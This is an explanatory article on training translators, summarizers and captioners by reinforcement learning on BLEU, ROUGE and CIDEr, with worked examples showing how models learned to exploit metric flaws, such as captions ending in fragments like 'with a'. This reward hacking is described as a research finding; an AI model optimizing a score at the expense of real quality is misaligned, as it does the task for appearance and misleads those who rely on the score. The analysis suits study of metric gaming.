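# Reinforcement learning on ROUGE, BLEU and other automatic metrics, and the unreadable text it produced

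## How text generators were trained and scored before 2015

Reinforcement learning on automatic metrics is a method for training programs that write text, such as translators, summarizers and image captioners. The program writes a text, a formula scores it by comparing it with one that a person wrote for the same input, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Researchers took up the method in 2015, using formulas they already used to grade their systems: BLEU for translation, ROUGE for summaries and, soon after, CIDEr for image captions. Scores went up, but some systems also wrote fragments or captions that stopped in the middle of a phrase, and some dialogue agents drifted into codes that only the agents shared.

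### Writing one token at a time

The standard neural text generator of 2014 was the encoder-decoder, which emits one token (a word or part of a word) at each step. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes it as two recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from each step to the next. The encoder reads the input symbol by symbol, and its last state serves as a summary of the whole input. The decoder computes each output token from that summary, its own current state and the previous token. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that a single fixed-length vector could not hold enough information about a whole sentence. They let the decoder search the source at every step for the parts relevant to the next word, a mechanism now called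 attention. The model also assigns a probability to a special token that ends the text, so it has to learn in training where to stop.

For an input $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns the probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

The training data consist of inputs paired with references, the human-written texts that the model should imitate. Maximum-likelihood training, or cross-entropy training, adjusts $\theta$ to make each reference $y^*$ probable, which amounts to minimizing

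$$L_{\mathrm{ML}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x).$$

At each position, the model receives the true preceding words and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The loss depends only on the probability it gave to the word the human wrote next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a more readable scale, as $\exp(L_{\mathrm{ML}}/T)$, the exponential of the average loss per token. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe it as roughly the number of words the model is choosing among. They give a perplexity of 50 for a good language model on one of their datasets and about 10,000, the size of the vocabulary, for an untrained one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, not the quality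 of the text it generates.

To generate text, the model needs a rule for choosing among its predictions. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, but it can miss the most probable text. If the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, greedy decoding chooses A and produces a text with probability 0.30, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces these errors by keeping several partial texts at once. The translation system in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) kept a small number of them, extended each with every word in the vocabulary, and treated a text as complete once the end token appeared. It did well when it kept only one partial text, and keeping two gave most of the benefit of beam search. Ranzato and colleagues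 put the usual gain from beam search at one or two BLEU points, with computation that grows in proportion to the number of partial texts kept.

### What BLEU and ROUGE count

BLEU and ROUGE are overlap metrics: they count word sequences that the output shares with one or more references. The unit is the n-gram, a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. BLEU, which dates from 2002, starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference:

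$$p_n = \frac{\text{matched n-grams in the output}}{\text{all n-grams in the output}}.$$

BLEU clips the match count, so an n-gram counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference that contains it most often. Without clipping, an output of "the" repeated four times would have perfect single-word precision against any reference containing "the". With clipping, if the reference contains "the" twice, only two of the four words count as matches.

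Precision alone also favours short, safe outputs. BLEU therefore multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, which is 1 when the output is longer than the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise, where $c$ is the output's length and $r$ the reference's. A two-word output against an eight-word reference keeps only 5% of its score. The full formula takes the geometric mean of the precisions, usually for $n$ from 1 to 4 with equal weights:

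$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big).$$

BLEU is a geometric mean, so it is zero if any of its factors is zero. This rarely matters for a whole test set, because BLEU pools its counts over all sentences before dividing. But reinforcement learning needs a score for each sampled sentence, and a short sentence often has no matching four-word run, which makes its score zero.

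ROUGE came two years later, for scoring summaries, and was originally based on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. With recall $R$ and precision $P$, the combined score F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$. Instead of n-grams, ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference, and its precision is the length of the series divided by the length of the output.

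Lin (2004) showed the reason for adding ROUGE-L with an example in his slides for the Barcelona workshop where he presented ROUGE. The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share the same three words and one word pair with the reference "police killed the gunman", so they get the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores. ROUGE-L scores the first output higher because it has three words in the same order as the reference, while the second has only two.

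Recall never falls when an output gets longer, so padding can raise a recall score without the penalty it would bring under F1. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) measured how much scoring choices like this change ROUGE, using a baseline that copies the first three sentences of a news article. Reporting recall instead of F1, which is now standard, raised the baseline's ROUGE-1 score by 10.88 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Reducing words to their stems before matching raised it by 1.68. The five best systems on the same dataset differed by 0.50 points on average. Grusky also reviewed 2,834 papers that report ROUGE and judged that only 20% gave enough detail to reproduce the score. A half-point gain over a score copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a system is better.

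### One reference, three outputs

The reference sentence is "the storm closed the airport for two days". The table shows the scores for a fluent paraphrase of it, a copy with its two halves swapped, and a copy with its words in reverse order.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad weather shut the airport for 48 hours | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0 |
| airport for two days the storm closed the | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
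| days two for airport the closed storm the | 1.00 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

All three sentences have eight tokens, like the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are equal and the brevity penalty is 1. The swapped copy is a broken sentence, but it scores highest or ties for first in every column. It matches all eight single words, six of seven pairs, four of six triples and two of five four-word runs, and the geometric mean of those fractions is 0.69. The paraphrase would satisfy an editor, but it shares only "the airport for" with the reference. It has no matching four-word run, so its BLEU score is zero. A common fix adds one to the match counts and totals for runs of two words or more. The BLEU scores then become 0.29, 0.75 and 0.23, and the swapped copy still scores far higher than the other two.

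ROUGE-1 depends only on which words appear, so reversing the sentence doesn't lower its score. ROUGE-2 and BLEU depend on word order, but only within a window of two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. Swapping the halves of the sentence therefore affects only the windows that span the point where the halves now meet. ROUGE-L depends on order across the whole sentence, but the reversed copy scores the same as the paraphrase because "the closed the" happens to survive as a subsequence. None of the scores reflects the dangling "the" at the end of the second output. All the metrics treat a synonym as an error, the same as a random word.

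BLEU can give a real machine translation and a scrambled version of it the same score. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) took an 18-token translation from a 2005 evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, and cut it wherever two neighbouring words did not form a pair found in a reference. Reordering the pieces does not lower the score, because no matching n-gram crosses a cut. A version that opens with "which will he was , when taken" scores the same as the original. An output with $k$ tokens and $b$ matching pairs has at least $(k-b)!$ such orderings, which is $8! = 40{,}320$ here. For some sentences in the evaluation, the count exceeded $10^{73}$. Replacing "when" and "taken", the two words that matched no reference, with "black" and "helicopters" would also leave the score unchanged.

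### What the metrics were for

BLEU was still useful for its original purpose, which was to let developers track changes to a system from week to week without slow, expensive human evaluation. Papineni and colleagues reasoned that single-word matches would reflect adequacy, how much of the meaning comes across, and that longer matches would reflect fluency, how well the text reads. Lin made the same claim about longer n-grams in ROUGE. Human judges in the NIST evaluations rated adequacy and fluency on separate five-point scales.

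The claim about fluency held as long as the systems were built to write ordinary sentences anyway. Among such outputs, the ones with more long matches also tend to read better. This pattern comes from the text that translation systems happened to produce, and the table shows that the formula does not guarantee it.

Callison-Burch and colleagues compared BLEU with human scores for seven Arabic-to-English entries in the 2005 evaluation. When they left out one entry, BLEU accounted for most of the variation in human ratings of adequacy ($R^2 = 0.87$) and fluency ($R^2 = 0.74$). With that entry included, the $R^2$ values fell to 0.14 and 0.002. The entry ranked first with the human judges but sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine-translated phrases and editing the result. Seven entries is a small sample, but the pattern fits the researchers' suggestion that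 BLEU can rank similar systems but may fail to rank systems of different kinds.

The metrics were thus built to compare systems that had not been trained on them, though the separation was never complete. Most of the remaining six entries had used minimum error rate training, a 2003 procedure that raises a translation system's BLEU score by tuning the weights the system uses to combine its component scores. Training a whole neural network on BLEU is a much less constrained search, since it can change every word of the output, and none of the systems behind the 2005 correlations were trained that way.

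### Two gaps between training and testing

By 2015, researchers typically trained translation and summarization models on one criterion and scored them on another. Ranzato and colleagues distinguished two problems. In *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues (2020) still listed these five years later as the standard reasons for using reinforcement learning.

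Exposure bias arises because a model predicts each word from the preceding words of the reference during maximum-likelihood training, but from its own earlier output at test time. If it writes "the storm closed two", that prefix may resemble nothing in its training data. An unfamiliar prefix makes the next prediction less reliable, which makes the following prefix stranger still, and errors can pile up along the sentence.

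The other problem is that cross-entropy penalizes each token separately, while BLEU and ROUGE score a finished text. A model can lower its loss by raising the probability of a word from 0.3 to 0.4, but if greedy decoding would have chosen that word anyway, the output and its score stay the same. A tiny shift in probability can also flip one early word and change the rest of the sentence. For the same reason, nobody can train on BLEU by ordinary gradient descent. The score depends on discrete word choices, so it stays flat and then jumps as the parameters change, and its slope doesn't show how to improve it.

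### REINFORCE

The way around this is to stop asking for the slope of the score of one text. The *average* score over all the texts that a model might write changes smoothly with the parameters, because the probabilities do. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient of that average. In its vocabulary the text generator is a policy, each choice of a token is an action, and the score of the finished text is the reward $r(y)$. The aim is to maximize

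$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y).$$

The reward of a given text does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient falls on the probabilities alone. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[r(y) \sum_{t} \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x)\Big].$$

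The last expression is an average over texts the model generates, so sampling can approximate it. The model generates a text, the metric scores it, and the update raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to the score. The update doesn't require a derivative of $r$, so any score can be used. The procedure also deals with exposure bias, because the model continues its own prefixes during training.

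In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. ROUGE and BLEU are never negative, so every sampled text with a score above zero gets a push upward, including the poor ones. Learning then depends on good texts getting a slightly harder push than bad ones, a difference that emerges only after many samples. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward repairs much of this. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled text, the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged:

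$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

If two samples score 0.30 and 0.34, training without a baseline raises the probability of both nearly equally. Subtracting a baseline of 0.32 changes the weights to −0.02 and +0.02, so the update moves probability from the lower-scoring text to the higher-scoring one. Ranzato and colleagues used linear regression to predict the baseline from the network's internal state. Self-critical training, a later variant, uses the score of the model's greedy output as the baseline.

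Set beside maximum likelihood, the update looks familiar. Let $p_t$ be the vector of predicted probabilities at step $t$ and $\mathbf{1}(w)$ a vector with a 1 at word $w$ and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of each loss with respect to the network's outputs just before they become probabilities is

$$\text{maximum likelihood: } p_t - \mathbf{1}(y^*_t) \qquad\qquad \text{REINFORCE: } (r - b)\,\big(p_t - \mathbf{1}(y_t)\big).$$

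REINFORCE replaces the human's word $y^*_t$, the target in maximum likelihood training, with the model's own word $y_t$, and scales the update by the reward minus the baseline. The whole text gets a single reward, so every token in it receives the same credit. Suppose a model samples the first two outputs in the table above, with BLEU as the reward and a baseline of 0.35. The update makes every token of "airport for two days the storm closed the" more likely in its context, including the stray final "the" and the end-of-text token after it, and makes every token of the paraphrase less likely.

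A model's starting point determines whether it ever samples a high-scoring sentence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word texts, and a policy that picks words at random will practically never produce one that scores well enough to learn from. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. They instead started with a model that maximum-likelihood training had already brought close to ordinary language, then used the reward to move it gradually away from that starting point.

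## 2015 and 2016: the test metric becomes the training reward

The first obstacle to training on the test metric was that REINFORCE, starting from a random model, almost never samples a text that earns a reward. Ranzato and colleagues trained a summarizer on news headlines that averaged about ten words, with a vocabulary of 6,828 words. If an untrained model picks ten words at random, the chance that any of its nine pairs of adjacent words matches one of the nine in the reference is about one in 576,000. The training set had 179,414 headlines, so a model that samples one text for each would score above zero on ROUGE-2 about once in three passes through the data. All the other samples would score zero and contribute nothing to training.

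### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues called their solution MIXER, for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce. It brings in the reward from the end of the text backwards. For headlines of up to 15 words, the schedule was:

1. For 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the model trains on cross-entropy alone.
2. For the next five epochs, cross-entropy still trains every word except the last two. The model samples those two itself, ROUGE-2 supplies a reward, and REINFORCE updates the model on the sampled words.
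3. Every five epochs, REINFORCE takes over two more words, so that it covers the last four, then the last six, and so on.
4. The schedule ends when REINFORCE trains the whole headline and cross-entropy has dropped out.

Captioning used the same schedule. Translation started with 25 epochs of cross-entropy, then extended reinforcement learning backward from the end of the sentence three words at a time. Starting at the end keeps the search small. Two free words allow 47 million endings, compared with about $10^{57}$ possible 15-word headlines, and the pre-trained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible ones. Both the pre-training and the gradual schedule were needed. When the researchers combined the two losses from a random start without the schedule, training still made little progress.

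The reward was BLEU for translating TED talk subtitles from German to English and for captioning images, and ROUGE-2 recall for writing headlines. The table gives test scores with greedy decoding, measured by the same metric as the reward.

| Task | Cross-entropy | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

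Data as Demonstrator (DAD) is a useful comparison because it addresses exposure bias without a reward. During training it sometimes feeds the model's own previous word back in, but the target is still the reference word at that position. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again. Despite this flaw, DAD gained 2.4 points on translation, compared with MIXER's 3.0. On headlines it scored below plain cross-entropy, so this way of handling exposure bias can't explain MIXER's gain there.

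The headline experiment also gave an early sign that the gains might be specific to the rewarded metric. Training on ROUGE-2 raised the summarizer's ROUGE-2 score but lowered its BLEU score by more than a quarter, from 8.16 to 5.80. Training on BLEU raised BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1, which was above the cross-entropy model's score but below the ROUGE-trained model's. Part of this asymmetry may come from the recall form of ROUGE-2, which doesn't penalize extra words. Ranzato and colleagues took these results as evidence for training on whichever metric the test will use. The results also show that training on one metric can lower another that is supposed to measure the quality of the same headlines.

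Nobody rated the outputs, but the paper includes a few headlines, which the researchers call anecdotal. In one source sentence, the Greek prime minister warns that the country risks bankruptcy if it doesn't take radical extra measures. MIXER's headline begins "greece does not take radical measures to" and ends with a placeholder for a rare word and "deficit", so it presents the condition in his warning as a fact. The cross-entropy headline, which starts "greece warns", isn't good either, and a few examples can't show which system people would have preferred.

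### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, arrived at a very similar update from an older tradition in translation research. They used the negative of a smoothed sentence-level BLEU score as the loss, and trained the model to minimize the risk, which is the average loss over the texts the model might write, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a sentence has only three possible translations, with losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. If the probabilities change to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the risk falls to −0.83.

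Real sentences have far too many translations to list. The method therefore draws 100 samples from the model, removes duplicates, adds the reference $y^*$ and treats the resulting set $S$ as if it were complete:

$$\tilde R = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\Delta(y, y^*), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the loss and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights $Q$ follow the model's own probabilities. Differentiating gives

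$$\nabla \tilde R = \alpha \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\big(\Delta(y, y^*) - \tilde R\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Minimum risk training uses a policy gradient whose baseline is the average loss of the candidates. MIXER, by contrast, draws one sample per input and needs a separate regression to estimate its baseline.

Shen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which nearly erases differences in probability, so a candidate 100,000 times less likely than another still gets 94% as much weight. BLEU dropped sharply when $\alpha$ was 0.1. Adding the reference to the samples also matters because it has the lowest possible loss. The update therefore raises its probability along with those of the better samples, which preserves some of the effect of likelihood training.

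The gains were large for Chinese to English, between 5.2 and 7.2 BLEU points on five test sets. They were smaller for English to French (29.88 to 31.30) and English to German (16.45 to 18.02). The researchers suggested that the four references per sentence in the Chinese data and the greater distance between Chinese and English might both have helped. Training on BLEU also improved scores on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. Training on TER improved TER but slightly lowered BLEU, and it cut the score on NIST, another overlap metric, from 8.26 to 6.02.

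Shen and colleagues also had two people compare translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced them. One evaluator preferred the minimum risk version for 54 sentences and the likelihood version for 22, and the other preferred them for 53 and 25. Chance alone would rarely produce such a split. In one example from the paper, the likelihood model wrote "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant" where the minimum risk model correctly wrote "two senate foreign policy assistants". The comparison is evidence that training on BLEU can improve translations, though it comes from one language pair with an unusually large BLEU gain.

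The method spread quickly to summarization. In *Neural Headline Generation with Sentence-wise Optimization*, Ayana, Shen and colleagues (2016) used ROUGE-1 recall as the reward for English headlines and raised recall on a standard test set from 24.92 to 30.41. Padding can't fully explain the gain, because F1 also rose on a second test set, from 32.67 to 36.54. Ayana and colleagues suggested that ROUGE-1 worked well as a reward because it correlates with human judgment. The evidence for that correlation dated from 2004, before anyone had trained neural summarizers on the metric. Researchers were still using the procedure in 2023, when *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* applied it to the study of automatic metrics themselves.

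Some of the BLEU gain came from output length. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Neubig, 2016) reports on seven Japanese-to-English models whose translations were about 10% too short and averaged 23.5 BLEU after likelihood training. Adding a bonus for each output word at decoding time, with no retraining, raised the average to 25.2. Minimum risk training without the bonus raised it to 26.1, so the bonus alone recovered about two thirds of the gain. Human judges in a shared evaluation gave a combination of minimum risk models 48.25 and a combination of likelihood models 47.50. The two combinations had similar BLEU scores, so this near-tie does not show whether people would have noticed the BLEU gain that minimum risk training can add.

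### Actor-critic training

MIXER and minimum risk training give every token in a text the same credit. Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each possible next token. The value $Q(a)$ is the score the text can expect if the generator, here called the actor, writes token $a$ and then continues by sampling. The gradient for the actor sums over the whole vocabulary at each step:

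$$\nabla J \approx \sum_t \sum_a \nabla p_\theta(a \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x)\; Q(a;\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The critic receives the reference as an input, which is legitimate because the critic is used only in training. To give the critic more frequent feedback, the researchers scored every partial text and rewarded each token with the change in score it caused.

Assigning credit more finely to each word doesn't correct the metric's own mistakes. Suppose the reference is "the storm closed the airport for two days" and the model writes "airport for two days the storm closed the". Without its last word, this output has a BLEU score of 0.52. Adding "the" raises the score to 0.69, because it completes matches of two, three and four words and removes the brevity penalty. Under plain BLEU, a perfect critic would therefore steer the actor toward writing the stray word.

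The method needed several extra measures in training. Bahdanau and colleagues pre-trained the actor on likelihood and then the critic on the actor's samples. They also had to penalize extreme values, because the critic sometimes gave very high values to tokens that the actor almost never chose. The actor's choices tended to become deterministic, which made the gradient vanish, and adding a likelihood term helped. A follow-up, *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018), still required likelihood pre-training and found that continuing it helped prevent divergence.

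On the TED data, actor-critic training raised BLEU from 19.33 to 21.66 with greedy decoding. REINFORCE with the critic as its baseline did better, at 22.24, although its gradient is noisier. Training on the model's own samples slowed or even reversed progress on the training set, but improved results on held-out data. On a dataset of 153,000 sentence pairs, this protection against overfitting made it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the reward itself.

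Better decoding also reduced the advantage. With beam search, the actor-critic gain fell from 2.3 points to 1.0 on the TED data and from 1.5 to 0.4 on a much larger English-to-French dataset. MIXER's translation gain had shrunk similarly, from 3.0 points to about 1.6, going by values that Bahdanau and colleagues read off a graph.

### Google's translation system

Google researchers used a task reward in two ways in 2016. *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) kept the likelihood loss but trained on altered versions of the references, sampling those with higher reward more often. The reward was closeness to the original reference in edit distance, and the paper reported gains in translation and speech recognition. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) used policy gradients on a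 much larger model, with eight layers each in the encoder and decoder.

They did not use BLEU as the reward because it was designed for a whole corpus and has "some undesirable properties when used for single sentences". The most obvious is the zero score for any sentence without a matching four-word run. Their substitute, GLEU, pools all runs of one to four tokens and takes the lower of precision and recall:

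$$\mathrm{GLEU} = \min\left(\frac{\text{matches}}{\text{n-grams in the output}},\; \frac{\text{matches}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}\right).$$

Padding lowers precision and cutting words lowers recall, so neither is an easy way to a higher score. But GLEU is still a count of local overlap. Against the storm sentence, the paraphrase "bad weather shut the airport for 48 hours" gets 0.23, the copy with its halves swapped gets 0.77, and the copy in reverse word order gets 0.31. The word salad still beats the paraphrase. (An unrelated metric has the same name. *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a GLEU that also takes account of n-grams in the uncorrected sentence, and there human raters did prefer the reward-trained system.)

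Wu and colleagues first trained the model on likelihood until it converged, which took about six days on 96 graphics processors for English to French. They then spent about three more days on a mixed objective:

$$O = 0.017 \cdot O_{\mathrm{ML}} + O_{\mathrm{RL}}.$$

$O_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the expected GLEU score, with the average over 15 samples as the baseline. The two terms are of similar size even though $O_{\mathrm{ML}}$ has a weight of only 0.017, because GLEU lies between 0 and 1 while $O_{\mathrm{ML}}$ adds up log-probabilities over the whole sentence. At the loss of about 1.46 per token that the paper reports for English to French, a 25-token sentence contributes about −0.6 after weighting.

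English-to-French BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. English-to-German BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60, even though it had risen by about 0.4 on the development data. As in Neubig's experiments, simpler fixes produced some of the same gain. On the English-to-French development set, reinforcement learning added 1.7 points with plain beam search, but only 0.8 when the decoder corrected for length and for untranslated parts of the source.

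Wu and colleagues then had people who knew both languages rate English-to-French translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). They used combinations of eight models for this test:

| Translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
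| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

The BLEU gain of 0.81 did not raise the ratings. The paper offers three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it. The results in the table don't show which of these is right. Between the phrase-based and the neural system, a difference of one BLEU point corresponded to about 0.18 rating points. At that rate, reinforcement learning would have raised the ratings by 0.14. But those systems differ in kind, so the rate may not apply here, and the ratings were noisy. One French sentence with grammatical errors and a changed meaning got a 6, a rating the researchers said they disagreed with. The test may therefore have missed a small improvement, or there may have been none. Because of this result, Wu and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their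 experiments on Google's own production data.

### What researchers believed at the end of 2016

Most of these researchers saw metric training as a generally useful method. Ranzato and colleagues stressed that it works with any reward and any model, Shen and colleagues expected it to help in other language tasks, and Bahdanau and colleagues named captioning and dialogue as next steps. Even Wu and colleagues, who reported in their abstract that human evaluation did not reflect the BLEU gains, wrote that refining a strong model with a task reward "improves the results considerably".

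The missing evidence was mostly about readability. The human comparisons by Shen, Neubig and Google all concerned translation, and each asked for a single overall judgment. The NIST evaluations of the previous decade had scored fluency separately. Under a single judgment, a system that became more accurate but less grammatical could have come out even. Google's paper includes sample translations from before reinforcement learning but none from after it, so readers could not check for this themselves. None of these experiments covered text longer than a sentence.

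Researchers also had no check independent of the metric. Shen and colleagues trained on sentence-level BLEU, tuned their settings by BLEU and reported BLEU. Google stopped training when BLEU on the development set no longer rose. If the text had started to get worse in ways that BLEU does not measure, training would have continued.

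## 2016 to 2018: image captions that end in the middle of a phrase

In image captioning, researchers counted how often training on a metric produced captions with broken endings. Most of this work used COCO, a Microsoft collection of 123,287 photographs, each with at least five captions by different people. Having several human captions per image lets a metric score a new caption by how well it agrees with them as a group. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) proposed a metric of this kind and reported that it matched human judgments of consensus better than existing metrics did. CIDEr became the usual reward for training captioning models.

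### How CIDEr weighs a match

BLEU gives every matching n-gram of a given length the same credit. CIDEr gives more credit to rare ones. The weight of an n-gram $k$ in a text $z$ is

$$g_k(z) = \frac{\text{count of } k \text{ in } z}{\text{all n-grams in } z} \cdot \log \frac{\text{all images}}{\text{images with } k \text{ in a reference}}.$$

The word "a" occurs in the references for nearly every image, so its weight is close to zero, while "giraffe" has a high weight. The weights of all n-grams of length $n$ form a vector $g^n$. CIDEr compares the vector of the caption $c$ with that of each of the $m$ references $s_j$ by their cosine, which is 1 if the two have the same n-grams in the same proportions and 0 if they share none:

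$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c, S) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}.$$

COCO's evaluation server uses a variant called CIDEr-D, which has two safeguards against gaming. It limits the credit for a repeated n-gram to the n-gram's weight in the reference. It also multiplies each comparison by $e^{-d^2/72}$, where $d$ is the difference in word count between caption and reference. A difference of two words lowers the score by 5%. Published scores include a factor of 1,000, so a score of 106 means an average similarity of about 0.106.

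Neither safeguard concerns grammar. CIDEr compares at most four words at a time, as BLEU does, and ignores where in the sentence a match occurs. The captioning results of 2016 to 2018 contradict *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which describes CIDEr as intrinsically capturing grammar.

### Self-critical training

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, simplified REINFORCE by using the model's own greedy output as the baseline. For each image, the model writes one caption $y$ by sampling and another, $\hat y$, by greedy decoding. The metric scores both, and the update follows

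$$\big(r(y) - r(\hat y)\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Training makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the caption the model would produce at test time. That second caption's score is the baseline, so the method doesn't need a second network to estimate one, unlike MIXER and actor-critic training. The researchers still pre-trained every model on likelihood, but for COCO they found they could then train on whole sentences at once, without MIXER's gradual schedule.

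Training on CIDEr-D raised a simple model's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 106.3 with greedy decoding. On COCO's server, a combination of four larger models scored 114.7; the previous best was 104.9. Training on CIDEr-D also raised BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, an overlap metric that accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. Training on METEOR raised that score from 24.1 to 25.9 but cut CIDEr to 80.5 and BLEU from 28.6 to 25.3. No mixture of metrics did better overall than CIDEr-D alone, so Rennie and colleagues concentrated on it.

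They reported no human ratings, but judged from sample captions printed in the paper that self-critical training made their attention models more accurate and more confident. For a photograph of a boat beside a building, for example, the average probability per word in the top caption rose from about 0.29 to 0.82.

Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, called the method the new standard for training captioning models. Luo replaced its greedy baseline with the average score of the other captions sampled for the same image.

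### Why "with a" earned a reward

Rennie and colleagues report in an appendix that counting the end-of-text token as a word in the scoring was crucial to these results, because it eliminated fragments such as "with a" and "and a". When they left the token out, these fragments accounted for most of the gain, despite the safeguards in CIDEr-D.

Suppose the reference caption is "a man rides a horse with a dog", and the model has recognized the man and the horse but not the dog. It can end its caption after "horse", end it after "with a", or guess a noun to follow "with a". The table shows the part of the CIDEr-D score that comes from word pairs. The values are based on a weight of 1 for the common pairs "a man" and "with a", and a weight of 4 for all other pairs. A weight of 1 corresponds to a pair that occurs in the captions for 37% of images, and a weight of 4 to one that occurs for about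 2%.

| Caption | End token not scored | End token scored |
|---|---|---|
| a man rides a horse | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| a man rides a horse with a | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| a man rides a horse with a hat | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Without the end token, the fragment scores highest. It gets credit for "horse with" and "with a" and ends before the noun, which the model could get wrong. The length penalty also favors the fragment, because it is closer in length to the reference than the caption that stops at "horse" is.

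Self-critical training then reinforces this pattern. If the greedy caption stops at "horse" and a sample adds "with a", the sample scores 0.20 above the baseline, so training makes it more likely, including the end token after "a". Once the fragment becomes the greedy caption, the baseline is 0.88. A complete caption that adds "hat" as a guess then scores 0.08 below the baseline, and the update makes it less likely.

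A fragment can pay even if most of the references don't contain it. Let $w$ be the weight of an n-gram that is new to the caption, $f$ the share of references that contain it, and $s$ the caption's average cosine with the references before the addition. If the vectors of caption and references have similar lengths, the average cosine changes by about

$$\frac{w^2}{\|g^n(c)\|^2}\Big(f - \frac{s}{2}\Big).$$

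The new n-gram therefore raises the score whenever $f$ is greater than $s/2$. With five references, a match in just one gives $f = 0.2$, which is enough if $s$ is below 0.4. Typical scores correspond to an average similarity of about 0.1. The phrase "with a" is so common that at least one of the five references is quite likely to contain it, whatever the picture shows.

Scoring the end token adds a pair made up of the caption's last word and the token. Many captions end in "dog" or "hat", but almost none end in "a". Standard implementations treat an n-gram that no reference contains as if it occurred in the references for one image, which gives it the highest possible weight, 11.6 for the 113,287 images in the training set. The fragment therefore gains a heavily weighted pair that matches nothing, and its score drops from the highest in the table to the lowest.

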